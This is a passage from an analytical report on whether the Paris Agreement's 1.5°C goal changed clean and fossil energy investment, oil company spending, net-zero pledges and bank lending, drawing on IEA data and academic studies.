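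Investors may instead have bought green shares because they expected higher sales, while demanding the same return as before. The price rise would then mean that they expected Paris to raise the future profits of the greenest companies by several per cent, through laws and subsidies that governments had yet to pass. Investors' expectations would have changed, but construction would depend on whether governments passed those measures.

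A slightly higher interest rate is also unlikely to decide whether a fossil fuel project goes ahead. Suppose the owner of a hypothetical $2 billion coal power station borrows $1.4 billion to build it and sells $260 million of electricity a year. If lenders add half a percentage point to the interest rate because of climate risk, the owner pays an extra $7 million in the first year, less than 3% of revenue. That could stop a barely profitable project, but a modest change in the price of coal or gas would matter more. A refusal to lend at any interest rate would have a much larger effect, at least if no other bank made the loan instead.

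The investors in these studies also cannot influence many of the most important projects. State-owned companies build much of the new coal capacity in China and India, often with loans from state-owned banks. A government can therefore finance a power station even if shareholders in New York and London value coal companies less.

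## Whether energy investment changed course

The world now invests about twice as much in clean energy each year as it did in 2015, after inflation, and about a fifth less in fossil fuels. Changes in share prices could explain very little of that shift. But most of the fall in fossil fuel investment came with the oil price crash that began in 2014. Most of the growth in clean energy investment came after 2020, when governments were also responding to a pandemic, a gas shortage and China's lead in manufacturing. The Paris Agreement may have added to this later growth, but the timing gives little reason to think the agreement started it.

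### What the IEA counts

The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) puts this year's energy investment at $3.4 trillion, up from $2.6 trillion in 2015, according to the IEA's launch slides. Both figures are in 2025 dollars, so they are adjusted for inflation. Less than half of the money went to clean energy ten years ago, according to *Five takeaways from IEA's report on world energy investment*, a summary by the American energy research group RMI. *Clean Energy Investment is on the Rise* (2025), by the energy software company LAUTEC, puts the share at 44%, and the 2015 split in the table follows from that figure.

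| Trillions of dollars | Clean | Fossil | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | about 1.1 | about 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 2023 | just over 1.7 | about 1.0 | about 2.7 |
| 2025 | 2.1 | about 1.1 | about 3.2 |
| 2026 (expected) | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

The 2023 figures are from the IEA, as reported by McCarthy in *Chart*, a column at the news site Canary Media. They are in older prices, so they look slightly low next to the other rows. The clean energy figure for 2025 is from the Energy Transitions Commission (2026), a think tank that brings together energy companies, banks and campaigners.

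"Clean" covers more than wind and solar farms. The table below breaks down the IEA's estimates for 2026.

| Clean investment, 2026 | $ billion | Fossil investment, 2026 | $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar power | 365 | Oil supply | just under 500 |
| Wind power | 200 | Gas supply | 330 |
| Hydropower and other renewable power | about 100 | Coal supply | 180 |
| Nuclear power | over 80 | Gas-fired power stations | nearly 120 |
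| Electricity grids | about 550 | Coal and oil power stations | the remainder |
| Batteries for the power system | over 100 | | |
| Efficiency | about 350 | | |
| Electric cars and other electrification | about 400 | | |
| Low-emissions fuels | about 30 | | |

Grids make up a quarter of the clean investment total, although they also carry electricity from coal and gas. According to its guide *Tracking energy investment*, the IEA spreads the cost of a power station evenly over the years between the final decision to build it and the start of operation, so a change of plans affects the totals gradually. For efficiency and electrification, the IEA counts only the extra cost compared with ordinary equipment. For example, buying a $40,000 electric car when a similar petrol car costs $30,000 adds $10,000 to clean investment.

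### Where the growth came from

China accounts for the largest part of the increase in clean energy investment. Its investment almost doubled between 2015 and 2024, to more than $625 billion, according to the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2025*. China contributed roughly $300 billion of the worldwide increase of about $1 trillion. It also invests more in fossil fuels than any other country. In 2026, China accounts for 30% of clean energy investment worldwide and 22% of fossil fuel investment.

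China's share of new solar capacity is even larger than its share of investment. The world added 605 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2025, of which China built 368 GW, according to pv magazine's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). The European Union added 69 GW, India 48 GW and the United States 43 GW.

American spending on renewables and low-emissions fuels almost doubled in ten years, but the IEA expects US solar investment to fall by a fifth in 2026 because of changes in federal policy. In Africa, total energy investment was a third lower in 2025 than in 2015. The continent has a fifth of the world's people but gets only 2% of global clean investment. Nearly all of these countries belong to the Paris Agreement, and the differences between them reflect how cheaply each can borrow and what its government subsidises.

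Spending on renewable power has fallen since 2024, partly because solar panels are cheaper and partly because China and the United States changed their policies. Grids are now the main source of investment growth, and spending on them is expected to rise by nearly 20% in 2026. Electric cars made up a quarter of new car sales worldwide in 2025, and in Southeast Asia their sales more than doubled in a year.

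### When the turning points came

The Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, could not have changed much of what companies built in 2016, because they had already approved most of those projects. But many solar farms take only a year or two to plan and build. If Paris quickly changed what investors expected, clean investment should have been growing noticeably faster by 2018 or 2019.

Nearly nine-tenths of the increase in clean energy investment between the Paris Agreement and 2026 came after 2020. In 2022 the IEA calculated that this investment had grown by just over 2% a year in the five years after the agreement, and by 12% a year since 2020. Starting from about $1.1 trillion, growth of 2% a year would have added only around $0.1 trillion by 2020.

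The IEA's *World Energy Investment* (2025) attributes the start of this rapid growth to the recovery packages that governments passed after the pandemic. It then credits economic, technological, industrial and security motives as well as climate policies. It says that cutting emissions is often not the main reason to invest in technologies that are already competitive.

Paris may still have had a delayed effect on clean investment. China announced its long-term carbon goals in 2020, the first round of updated NDCs was due the same year, and governments began to concentrate on 1.5°C in 2021. If the goal took several years to influence national plans, investment might have accelerated at about the time it did. But the recovery packages and the energy crisis came in the same years, and investment totals don't show how much each contributed. China's 2030 target for wind and solar capacity is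 also weak evidence of a delayed effect. The country reached it in 2024, six years early, so the target can't explain why construction continued.

Fossil fuel investment was well into a slump before the Paris conference opened, because oil prices had dropped. Prices fell by about half after 2014, as American shale producers and the OPEC countries pumped more oil than the world was buying. Large fossil fuel companies' capital spending, relative to the equipment they already owned, almost halved between 2014 and 2016, according to *Burn now or never?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Adolfsen, Heissel and colleagues.

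This also explains why clean investment overtook fossil investment in 2016, which McCarthy suggests may have been connected to Paris. By LAUTEC's figure, fossil investment was about $0.3 trillion higher in 2015. If clean investment grew at its average rate of 2%, that growth closed less than a tenth of the gap, and the rest closed because oil companies were spending less.

After oil prices recovered, fossil investment was roughly flat for the five years to 2023, and it has since edged up. If expectations about climate policy had caused the slump, investment should have kept falling. The IEA expects investment in gas supply in 2026 to be the highest in ten years, and investment in coal supply to be the highest since 2012.

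Oil supply is the exception, with investment heading for its third yearly decline in a row even though a war in the Middle East has raised prices. The IEA's explanation is that companies don't know how long high prices will last, drilling rigs are scarce, projects take years, and producers prefer to get more out of the fields they have. Doubts about future demand could also be part of the reason.

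### Why money totals mislead

A country that spends $10 billion a year on solar farms gets 5 GW a year if a gigawatt costs $2 billion, and 10 GW if the cost falls to $1 billion. The investment figures show no growth even though construction has doubled.

The IEA reports that solar investment rose 2.4 times between 2015 and 2025, from $170 billion to $400 billion, while yearly additions of solar capacity rose about tenfold, from 55 to 580 GW. (pv magazine gives 605 GW, from a different IEA publication.) The cost of a gigawatt fell by 76%, equivalent to a steady decline of about 13% a year. At that rate, the same yearly spending buys twice as much capacity after five years.

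This weakens the argument from timing. Clean investment grew by 2% a year between 2015 and 2020, but the amount people built could have grown much faster. Solar power made up only about 15% of that investment in 2015, though, so falling panel prices can't have masked a boom in the rest. To the extent that construction grew because panels were cheaper, the cause was whatever lowered their price, which may or may not have involved the goal.

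The IEA calculates that this year's investments across the whole energy system would cost nearly twice as much at 2015 prices. At those prices, energy investment has grown to around two and a half times its 2015 level, whereas spending has risen by only 31%. The higher figure is a kind of upper limit, since nobody would have bought so many solar panels and batteries at the old prices.

Other price changes distort the comparison in different ways. Grid equipment nearly doubled in price in the five years to 2025, so part of the rise in grid spending reflects higher prices rather than more equipment. Oil and gas projects became cheaper, so the drop in fossil fuel investment overstates the drop in drilling. The IEA counts only the extra amount that an electric car costs over a petrol car, so the many models in China that now cost no more than a petrol car add nothing to the total. If electric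 cars reached the same price as petrol cars everywhere, this part of clean investment would disappear even as sales rose.

### How oil and gas companies responded

Company data allow a closer test than world totals because climate policy threatened some companies more than others. An oil company that expects governments to restrict oil might drill less, because a new field could lose its customers before it has paid for itself. Or it might drill more now, to sell its oil before the restrictions take effect. Economists call this second response the green paradox.

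Adolfsen and colleagues found evidence for the green paradox. They studied 103 listed fossil fuel companies from 2010 to 2021. They counted two-word phrases about climate change in transcripts of each company's earnings calls up to 2015, and treated the half with the most mentions as the companies that expected climate policy to affect them most. Then they compared how much each half invested before and after Paris, relative to the equipment the companies already owned.

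After Paris, both more and less exposed companies cut their investment, but the more exposed ones cut less and invested 30 to 40% more than the less exposed ones. In the simplest version of the estimate, a less exposed company that used to invest $100 now invested about $46, and a more exposed one about $64. Calling this a rush to drill would overstate the finding. The difference came mainly from companies that invested only in extraction.

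Differences in company size and sensitivity to oil prices could also explain this result. The more exposed companies were much larger, with median assets of $27 billion against $7 billion, and their share prices moved less with the price of oil, so they could probably keep investing through a slump that forced smaller producers to stop. Adolfsen and colleagues allowed large and small companies to follow different trends and added several measures of sensitivity to oil prices, and the estimate persisted. It was also largest when they dated the change to the year of the agreement. These checks support the finding, but some doubt remains because each group had about fifty companies and oil prices crashed in the same year.

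Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023), in research published by the International Monetary Fund, came to the opposite conclusion. They also used text to measure each company's exposure to climate policy. They estimated that climate policies cut investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019, with the largest effect in Europe. Uncertainty about future policy also reduced investment. A peer-reviewed journal has since published the work as *The impact of climate policy on oil and gas investment* (2024).

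The two teams disagree mostly about whom to compare oil companies with. According to Adolfsen and colleagues, the IMF study compared them with companies in other industries. Cheap oil hurts oil producers but helps airlines and factories, so the gap between them would have widened after 2014 even without the treaty, and the oil price may explain some of the 6.5%. Comparing fossil fuel companies with each other avoids this problem but can't detect any effect that Paris had on all of them equally. Both groups did cut their investment, the less exposed companies by a little over half and the more exposed ones by about a third. Adolfsen and colleagues attribute the fall in both groups to the oil price, arguing that if climate policy had caused it, the most exposed companies would have cut the most.

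Any effect on total energy investment is small. Even if every oil and gas producer had cut its investment by 6.5%, the reduction at 2025 levels would be about $40 billion a year, a little over 1% of the total. The fall in the oil price reduced investment by several times as much.

Ownership also affects what companies do. *The role of ownership structure in oil and gas production*, a study from the Saudi research centre KAPSARC, found that international oil companies raised their oil output by 30 to 35% relative to state-owned ones after Paris. It attributes this partly to long-term differences between the two kinds of company and to market conditions, and doesn't treat it as a direct result of the agreement. But it suggests that when some producers pump less, others may replace that output.

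Outside the energy industry, *Do firms respond to commitments on climate change?* (Tank, Jain and Gopalakrishnan, 2023) found that manufacturers in countries with high emissions per person cut capital spending after Paris. Its sample is far larger, with 68,471 yearly observations of companies. However, many of these countries also export oil, gas or coal, and the fall in commodity prices hurt their economies at the same time.

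The effects of specific laws on investment are easier to detect than those of the Paris Agreement. *Climate policies and the extractive investments of oil and gas firms* (Le Lann, 2026) compared companies' spending on exploration and production as individual policies tightened in the countries where they operate. When European governments committed to phasing out oil and gas heating in buildings, companies that produce mainly at home made large, lasting cuts to their investment. Higher carbon prices led international companies to cut back only briefly. Subsidies for renewable energy perversely led domestic producers to extract faster. A rule that removes a particular group of customers by a known date seems to have changed more plans than a general signal did, and a temperature goal is a very general signal.

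Power companies have moved further towards clean energy than oil companies have, at least in rich countries. RMI reports that about $12 goes to clean electricity in those countries for every dollar that goes to fossil-fuelled electricity, compared with $6 in China and $2 in other developing countries. 2024 was the first year on record in which nobody in a rich country ordered a steam turbine for a coal-fired power station. China approved almost 100 GW of new coal plants that year.

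### Energy security and industrial policy

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave European governments a reason other than climate change to build wind and solar farms. Russia had cut its pipeline gas deliveries, and wind power reduced the amount of gas Europe had to import. China also wanted to depend less on foreign oil and gas, and to lead in new industries. The United States accounted for about 20% of the growth in clean energy spending between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA says lawmakers there acted partly to challenge China's position in manufacturing.

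Countries that import more fossil fuel than they export accounted for about 70% of that growth. These countries make most of the world's clean investment, with China, the EU, India, Japan and South Korea together making up 58% of it in 2026. Their large share of the growth is therefore not strong evidence that security was the main motive.

Investment in factories shows the industrial motive more directly, because a government that cared only about the temperature goal would have no reason to mind where its equipment came from. Investment in plants that make batteries, solar panels and similar equipment reached nearly $220 billion in 2023, according to the IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025*. It has since fallen below $200 billion because manufacturers can already make far more than customers buy. China accounted for about three-quarters of this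 investment in 2025.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 is the second energy shock within five years, this time mainly for Asia, which had been buying 80 to 90% of the Gulf's energy exports. The IEA sees early signs that the shock is speeding up electrification. In the first quarter, Chinese solar exports to Southeast Asia and Africa were more than double their level a year earlier, and sales of induction cookers in India rose at least tenfold when cooking gas ran short. Some of the increase in solar exports may have had other causes, since the Philippines, the largest buyer in the developing world, declared its energy emergency only in March. Annual investment will take longer to change, because companies had committed about three-quarters of this year's total before the war began.

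Investment in coal can help show whether governments are trying to limit warming or reduce their reliance on imports. A government trying to limit warming should build more solar power and less coal, while one worried about imports should build more of whatever it has at home, including coal. China and India have followed the second course. China's investment in mines for power-station coal has nearly doubled in a decade, and India's coal investment has tripled. After the last energy crisis, Asian importers put more money into both renewables and domestic coal, and the IEA expects the present crisis to keep existing coal plants running for longer.

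Europe's energy choices could reflect concern about either security or the climate, since it imports most of its fossil fuel and has strict climate laws. Climate policy may also have determined how governments pursued energy security. A country that had already planned its wind farms and trained people to build them could turn to wind quickly when gas ran short.

Some technologies have almost no buyers unless governments want to cut emissions, so investment in them shows roughly how much climate policy can bring about on its own. The IEA expects investment of nearly $10 billion in low-emissions hydrogen in 2026, and carbon capture received a little over $5 billion in 2025. Together they make up less than 1% of clean investment. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern across the economy, where progress is fast only in sectors in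 which clean technology already makes financial sense.

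## Whether net-zero pledges followed from the goal and changed conduct

Net-zero pledges are a good place to look for the influence of the Paris temperature goal. A company can build a solar farm for reasons unrelated to the climate, but it has little reason to promise net-zero emissions by 2050 unless someone has set a climate goal. A short series of dated documents connects the 1.5°C figure to the pledges, which covered about nine-tenths of the world economy by 2022. There is much less evidence that the pledges changed how governments, companies or banks behaved.

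### From a temperature to a date

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they asked the IPCC for a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, which it published in October 2018. In the report's model pathways with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C, global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. In the pathways for 2°C, they reach net zero around 2070. As Van Coppenolle, Blondeel and Van de Graaf note in *Reframing the climate debate* (2022), government delegates approve the summary of such reports line by line, so the IPCC's 195 member states had all accepted the 2050 date as a matter of science. This did not commit any of them to act on it. In December 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to support a motion at the UN climate talks to "welcome" the report.

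A net-zero date was easier to use than a temperature goal. Warming continues until net carbon dioxide emissions stop. No government controls the world's temperature, but each can choose a year for its own emissions to reach net zero. Farhana Yamin, a climate negotiator who began promoting the idea in 2013, thought the difference between 1.5 and 2°C was too vague for politicians and the public. With a net-zero date, countries also don't have to argue about which base year to measure cuts from, and the dispute over fairness becomes one about who should reach net zero first.

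Some countries would probably have promised net zero without a 1.5°C clause. Yamin's campaign began before Paris, and her informal network included Laurence Tubiana and Christiana Figueres, who both played leading parts in the Paris talks. New Zealand, Norway and Costa Rica had pledged carbon neutrality as early as 2007. In 2014 the IPCC reported that pathways likely to stay below 2°C needed near-zero emissions by the end of the century.

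The clause most plausibly changed the target date for net zero. A few campaigners, including a group of business leaders called the B Team, had asked for 2050 before the Paris conference, but the 2018 IPCC report gave that year scientific backing that nearly every government accepted.

### How the pledges spread

The British case comes closest to a documented effect. A week after the report came out, ministers asked their official climate advisers whether the UK should tighten its long-term target. In May 2019 the advisers recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made it law in June. Sweden had already legislated for 2045, but the UK was the first G7 country to pass such a law. The European Commission proposed 2050 for the EU in late 2018, and EU law now binds member states to work towards it.

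In September 2020 President Xi Jinping announced that China would reach carbon neutrality by 2060. Japan and South Korea soon followed, both choosing 2050. India had repeatedly refused to set a date, but at the UN talks in November 2021 Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a target of 2070, on condition that rich countries provide $1 trillion in climate finance.

The table below combines several counts. Those up to 2022 are mostly from Van Coppenolle and colleagues. Most of the output shares, and the figures for 2024 and 2025, are from Straub, Smit and colleagues' *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025), the annual report of the Net Zero Tracker database. The October 2021 shares are from the Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit's *Net zero targets are becoming mainstream in G20 governments and business* (2021), the 2023 share is from Hale (2023), and the latest count is from Dunne's *Factcheck*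 (2026).

| Date | Countries with a net-zero target | Share of world emissions | Share of world output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2018 | 24 | | |
| 2019 | at least 73 (December) | | 16% |
| 2020 | 127 (December) | 63% | 68% |
| 2021 | almost 150 (December) | 77% (October), 89% of carbon dioxide (December) | over 80% (October) |
| 2022 | 146 (May) | | 91% |
| 2023 | | | over 90% |
| 2024 | | about 87% | about 93% |
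| 2025 | 137 (September) | 74% | 77% |
| 2026 | 140 (May) | 74% | |

The early jump in net-zero pledges was less impressive than it looks, because many of the 66 governments that joined the new Climate Ambition Alliance at a UN summit in September 2019 showed no other sign of having a target. The Net Zero Tracker used to count members as having a proposed target, but it is now checking whether they have since confirmed one to the UN.

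The tracker's own count of countries with net-zero targets rose only modestly, from 124 in December 2020 to 137 in September 2025. Coverage rose faster in 2021 because the new countries included India, Russia and Saudi Arabia. It fell in 2025 mainly because the United States dropped its target. Of the 20 countries that emit the most carbon dioxide, only the United States and Iran now have no target.

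The IPCC report gave governments a common form of pledge and a reference date of around 2050, but several large emitters chose later dates. Many rich countries chose 2050, while China, Russia and Saudi Arabia chose 2060 and India chose 2070. China and India together emit more than a third of the world's carbon dioxide. If they keep to those dates, the world can reach net zero around 2050 only if other countries remove far more than they emit by then.

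### What else could have spread them

Van Coppenolle and colleagues describe how net-zero pledges spread, but they don't test rival explanations and leave the causes to later research. Several factors other than the Paris goal could also explain the spread.

Millions of people joined climate protests in 2019, the year the number of pledges began to rise quickly. But British ministers had asked for advice on a new target months before the large protests that April. The protests may still have made the law easier to pass. Many protesters also quoted the 2018 report, so some of their influence came from the goal.

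Imitation probably explains much of the spread of net-zero pledges. Research on international norms suggests that a norm starts to spread quickly once about a third of states have adopted it, and the alliance's 66 founding members made up about a third of states. In 2021, Saudi Arabia's energy minister dismissed the IEA's roadmap to net zero as coming from "La La Land", but his country announced a net-zero target late that year.

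*The net zero wave* (2024), a study of states and the largest listed companies from 2015 to 2023, found that countries that pledged early tended to have better-specified targets from the start than those that pledged late. We would expect this if the late pledgers were mainly copying others. The goal may still have had an effect, since it would also have spread pledges through imitation if it served as a focal point. But the finding does make the number of pledges a poor measure of how many governments intend to act.

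The same study found that the timing of pledges by both states and companies strongly tracked international campaigns, especially the UN's. This favours the treaty process over purely domestic causes as an explanation for the pledges. Companies on average set targets before countries did, so they weren't simply responding to laws at home. *Testing the Ambition Loop* (Eskander, Higham and colleagues, 2024) found that a national net-zero law made companies more likely to set targets, and that company targets made a law more likely. Some of this could be because governments and companies were reacting to the same UN summits.

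Elections matter most in explaining individual countries' pledges. Joe Biden campaigned on net zero by 2050, and his victory in November 2020 led the United States, the second-largest emitter, to adopt that target. Donald Trump dropped it, which lowered the share of world emissions covered by net-zero pledges by roughly 13 percentage points, more than any UN meeting has added since 2021. But elections in one country can't explain why more than a hundred others made similar pledges.

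The pandemic came too late to have started the spread of net-zero pledges, because the alliance formed in September 2019, but it could have encouraged more of them. China, Japan and South Korea all made their pledges in the second half of 2020, and most companies made theirs later. *Corporate Net Zero Targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) reports that, among 1,974 large companies, the number with a long-term net-zero target rose from 34 in 2019 to 1,276 in 2024. Recovery money may have made the pledges look more affordable, but it doesn't explain why companies in so many countries chose the same wording and, in most cases, the same target year.

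National circumstances seem to have had more influence on how demanding the promises were. *Climate ambition explained* used machine learning to identify which traits predict a country's ambition, measured as the emissions per person it would still allow itself between 2021 and its net-zero year. The predictors included the share of renewable energy, income from oil, gas and coal, and press freedom. Current emissions per person also predicted ambition, but this is partly because a country that starts with high emissions will emit more before reaching net zero.

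There is therefore a strong case that the goal shaped the form of the pledges and their 2050 date, but a weaker case that it led any particular government to make one. Without the 1.5°C clause, there would probably have been fewer pledges, with later dates.

### What the gap between promises and policies measures

Climate Action Tracker publishes four main projections of warming in 2100, each of which counts more promises than the last.

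| What governments do | Warming in 2100 | Difference from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue current policies | 2.7°C | |
| Also meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | 0.1°C |
| Also meet long-term targets that are binding or that they have submitted to the UN | 2.1°C | 0.5°C |
| Meet every target they have announced, including all net-zero pledges | 1.9°C | 0.2°C |

Most of the 0.8°C difference between the first and last rows depends on promises about the years after 2035. Targets for the next decade account for only 0.1°C.

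The 0.8°C measures how far promises exceed policies, not the effect of the pledges. The gap widens when a government announces a target and does nothing. It would also disappear if every government dropped its targets, though the world would be no cooler. Any effect of the pledges would have to appear in the first row, and that figure was the same in 2021, when most large emitters had just made their promises.

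### How firm the national pledges are

Van Coppenolle and colleagues counted 35 countries with net zero in law in May 2022, 44 with it in a policy document and 66 that had only declared or proposed it. Dunne's figures for May 2026 are 34 in law, 63 in a policy document and 39 declared or proposed, plus four countries that say they have already reached net zero. The pledges have become more official, but almost entirely through policy documents rather than laws. The Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit's *Net Zero Scorecard* (2026), based on the same database, lists 39 laws and 59 policy documents, so differences of a few countries may reflect how pledges are classified.

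Straub and colleagues report a faster improvement, with the share of national targets in law or formal policy rising from 52% in 2024 to 67% in 2025. Some of that rise is probably also due to reclassification, because the database had begun to replace its old entries for alliance members with what those countries had since submitted to the UN.

A net-zero law can still leave out a great deal. As of 2022, only about 40% of countries with a pledge covered all greenhouse gases, and more than three-quarters of governments didn't say whether they would pay for cuts elsewhere instead of making their own. Hale, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the rapidly-emerging landscape of net zero targets*, found 769 countries, regions, cities and companies with targets, of which 152 met minimum standards for timing, coverage, use of offsets and oversight. Straub and colleagues, using their own minimum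 requirements, found that 7% of company targets, 6.5% of regional targets and 4% of city targets met them. Both assessments cover how well a target is written, and emissions could still fall under a badly written one.

Brazil shows how loosely a pledge can be connected to policy. In 2021, President Jair Bolsonaro pledged net zero by 2050 on condition that other countries paid, but he had no binding policy to get there. His government also weakened the near-term targets in Brazil's NDC. His successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, restored the earlier targets, and the 2050 date remained in place.

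The effect of a national pledge on emissions is hard to isolate. British emissions have fallen by 54% since 1990, but most of that fall came before the 2019 law. Comparing countries with and without a pledge has the same weakness as Houskeeper's comparison of strict and loose NDCs, because governments keener to cut emissions promise more. Nearly all the large emitters also made their pledges within about three years, which leaves few similar countries to compare them with.

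### Whether companies cut emissions after pledging

Companies offer a better test, because there are many of them and they pledged at different times. Dietz and Hastreiter compared companies that had adopted a long-term net-zero target with companies that had not yet done so. Because the adopters already managed climate issues better than the rest, the researchers matched companies on size, emissions, quality of climate management, region and sector, which left 906 companies. They tracked emissions before and after each announcement, using data for 2015 to 2023.

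Before the announcements, emissions at companies with and without targets moved together. Afterwards, emissions at the companies with targets tended to be slightly lower, mainly after two or three years, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish a modest cut from none. A company that pledged in 2020 and cut emissions by the same amount each year to reach zero in 2050 would emit 10% less after three years. Average emissions across the whole sample, including companies without targets, fell by about 7% between 2019 and 2023, so a pledging company could have made part of that cut without differing much from its competitors.

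Dietz and Hastreiter found larger declines in a smaller dataset, which covers about 200 of the largest companies in sectors such as steel, electricity and oil, and measures emissions per unit of physical output, such as a tonne of steel. The declines were statistically significant for companies that pledged in 2021 and 2022 but not for those that pledged in 2019 and 2020. This is odd if pledges take time to work, because the earlier group had longer to act. The sample was also too small for matching, so the declines may be due to the kind of company that pledged rather than to the pledges.

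Dietz and Hastreiter also looked at management, which companies can change faster than industrial equipment. Companies without targets caught up with those that had them on basic steps, such as publishing emissions or making a board member responsible for climate policy, but companies with targets pulled ahead on harder ones, such as charging their own departments for carbon or planning for different climate scenarios. However, the improvement began in the year before the announcement, mostly among companies that pledged in 2021. Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that a pledge often formalises a change of strategy that is already under way. In those cases the pledge would not have caused the change, though it could make it harder to reverse.

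These results fit two different motives. Some companies may have pledged to look good. Others may be waiting to see whether governments are serious and whether clean equipment gets cheaper before they spend much, which is sensible for the company. Both groups would behave in much the same way in the first few years.

### Whether banks lent differently

Banks that joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in April 2021, promised to bring their lending and investment into line with net-zero emissions by 2050. They had 18 months to set interim targets for particular industries. At least 138 banks joined, together holding over 40% of the world's banking assets.

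*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) tested whether members kept this promise, using a European Central Bank register that covers nearly all lending to companies in the euro area. Members could have lent less to polluting industries because those industries wanted to borrow less, so the study combined three comparisons: lending before and after joining, to targeted and other industries, and by members and other banks.

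Suppose a member bank's lending falls by 10% in the industries it targeted and by 2% elsewhere, a difference of 8 percentage points. If other banks' lending falls by 9% in those industries and by 1% elsewhere, the difference is also 8 points, so the estimated effect of the pledge is zero.

Member banks did not reduce lending to their targeted industries by more than other banks did, and the estimates rule out an effect larger than 2.6%. For mining, which includes coal, oil and gas, they rule out an effect above 4%. The researchers also found no change in the interest rates members charged polluting companies, and no extra finance for renewable power projects.

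Bankers often reply that they can do more good by keeping a polluting customer and pressing it to change. Sastry and colleagues tested this too. Companies that borrowed from members were no more likely to set a climate target after their bank joined, and they did not significantly reduce the emissions they reported under the EU's trading system. The banks' own ratings for environmental and social conduct improved after they joined.

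The economist Omar Rachedi (2025) objects that members were about ten times larger than other banks, and that large and small banks fared differently during the pandemic. He also thinks the statistical method can mislead when banks join at different times. Finally, he points out that mining's share of lending fell at both kinds of bank, so perhaps all of them were moving away from fossil fuels and the members only announced it. In an earlier version of the paper, Sastry and colleagues reported that banks cut credit to the industries they had targeted, though no more than banks without a commitment did.

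Rachedi's point allows that Paris may still have influenced banks in general. The register can't be used to test this, because it begins in September 2018, after the agreement was adopted. But such an influence wouldn't show that the pledges had an effect, since banks that made none changed their lending just as much.

### The retreat from the alliances

The banking alliance lasted four and a half years. Its large members were much more comfortable with a distant goal than with limits on their immediate lending. As early as 2022, some American banks threatened to leave because the UN campaign that accredited the alliance's pledges had set stricter rules on phasing out coal, oil and gas. Large members also resisted the IEA's path to net zero, which would have ended finance for new fossil fuel exploration, and preferred the IPCC's, which had no such ban.

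By September 2025, a dozen North American banks had left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, and HSBC and Barclays had followed. The alliance tried to keep its members by loosening its requirements, and accepted a wider range of paths as compatible with the Paris Agreement, according to Sustainable Investor's *Banking on climate action*. It closed in October 2025. At its peak it had nearly 150 members with more than $75 trillion in assets, according to an opinion article at Trellis. A similar group for fund managers had suspended its work in January 2025, after BlackRock left.

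If membership had little effect on lending, leaving should have little effect either. The departures are still some evidence of what banks expected. They came as American politicians turned against such alliances, and banks that expected governments to enforce the temperature goal would have had a commercial reason to keep preparing for it, whether or not they belonged to one. Some may be doing so quietly, which researchers could check by repeating the lending study on the banks that left.

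The oil companies BP, Shell and Equinor have also weakened their near-term targets for emissions or clean energy, but most other companies have not followed. Straub and colleagues counted 1,245 of the world's largest listed companies with net-zero targets in September 2025, up from 1,144 a year earlier. The number rose even in the United States, from 279 to 304. Companies are evidently willing to keep a pledge when their government drops its own, perhaps because they sell in countries that haven't dropped theirs, or because keeping it costs them little.

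### Whether pledges work slowly

Defenders of the pledges can answer that all these studies were done too soon. Thomas Hale, a political scientist at Oxford, compares the process to a conveyor belt that carries voluntary promises towards binding rules. His main example is climate disclosure. Campaigners first persuaded companies to publish their emissions voluntarily, then governments organised international standards, and rules in several economies began to require disclosure. Thirty-six jurisdictions had adopted a common set of disclosure standards or were introducing them by 2025.

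If Hale is right, a net-zero pledge should change law and planning first, and emissions years later. Some evidence supports this. More countries have net zero in a policy document now than in 2022, and companies with targets have improved the harder parts of their planning. Courts and campaigners can also hold a government to its pledge, even if it made the pledge for show.

Earlier pledges also support the reply. By 2021, Climate Action Tracker's projection for current policies had fallen to the level it expected in December 2015 if governments kept their pledges. On this measure, policies took about six years to match what governments had promised before Paris. The pledges may not have caused the fall, but they were a fair guide to later policy.

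Progress in turning pledges into law can stall or reverse. The number of national net-zero laws has barely changed in four years, and the EU has weakened or delayed two of its main laws on corporate disclosure and responsibility. The 2015 pledges covered the following ten or fifteen years, when many of the politicians who made them would still be around. A government that pledges net zero by 2050 or 2070 has to do almost nothing itself unless it also sets interim targets, and current interim targets lower projected warming by only 0.1°C.

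Warming depends on total emissions, so delaying cuts leads to more warming even if a country reaches net zero on time. Suppose a country pledges in 2020 to reach net zero in 2050. If it cuts emissions in a straight line, it emits the equivalent of 15 years at its 2020 level. If it changes nothing until 2040 and then cuts to zero in a straight line over ten years, it emits the equivalent of 25 years, which is two-thirds more carbon dioxide.

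## Whether falling technology costs explain the change without the goal

The price of solar panels fell by more than 99% in the forty years before the Paris conference, so cheaper technology could explain most of what changed after 2015 without the temperature goal. The evidence supports much of this explanation. Governments did a great deal to make solar power cheap, sometimes for the sake of the climate, but they began the most important programmes before Paris. Industries where clean technology is still expensive have changed very little since the conference.

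### The case for cheap technology

An electricity company that needs a new power station in 2026 has good reason to choose solar or wind power even if it doesn't care about the climate. More than 90% of the large renewable projects that started up in 2025 produce electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuelled alternative, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), published by the International Renewable Energy Agency. A megawatt-hour (MWh) costs $33 on average from a new onshore wind farm and $44 from a new solar farm. The previous year's report, *Renewable power generation costs in 2024* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2025), put coal power at $73 and gas power at $85.

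Governments also want these technologies to support industry and energy security. China has more than 90% of the world's capacity for making solar panels and wants customers for its panels. After the Strait of Hormuz closed in early 2026, the Philippines sped up grid connections for 1,471 megawatts of renewable projects, while Thailand restarted coal plants.

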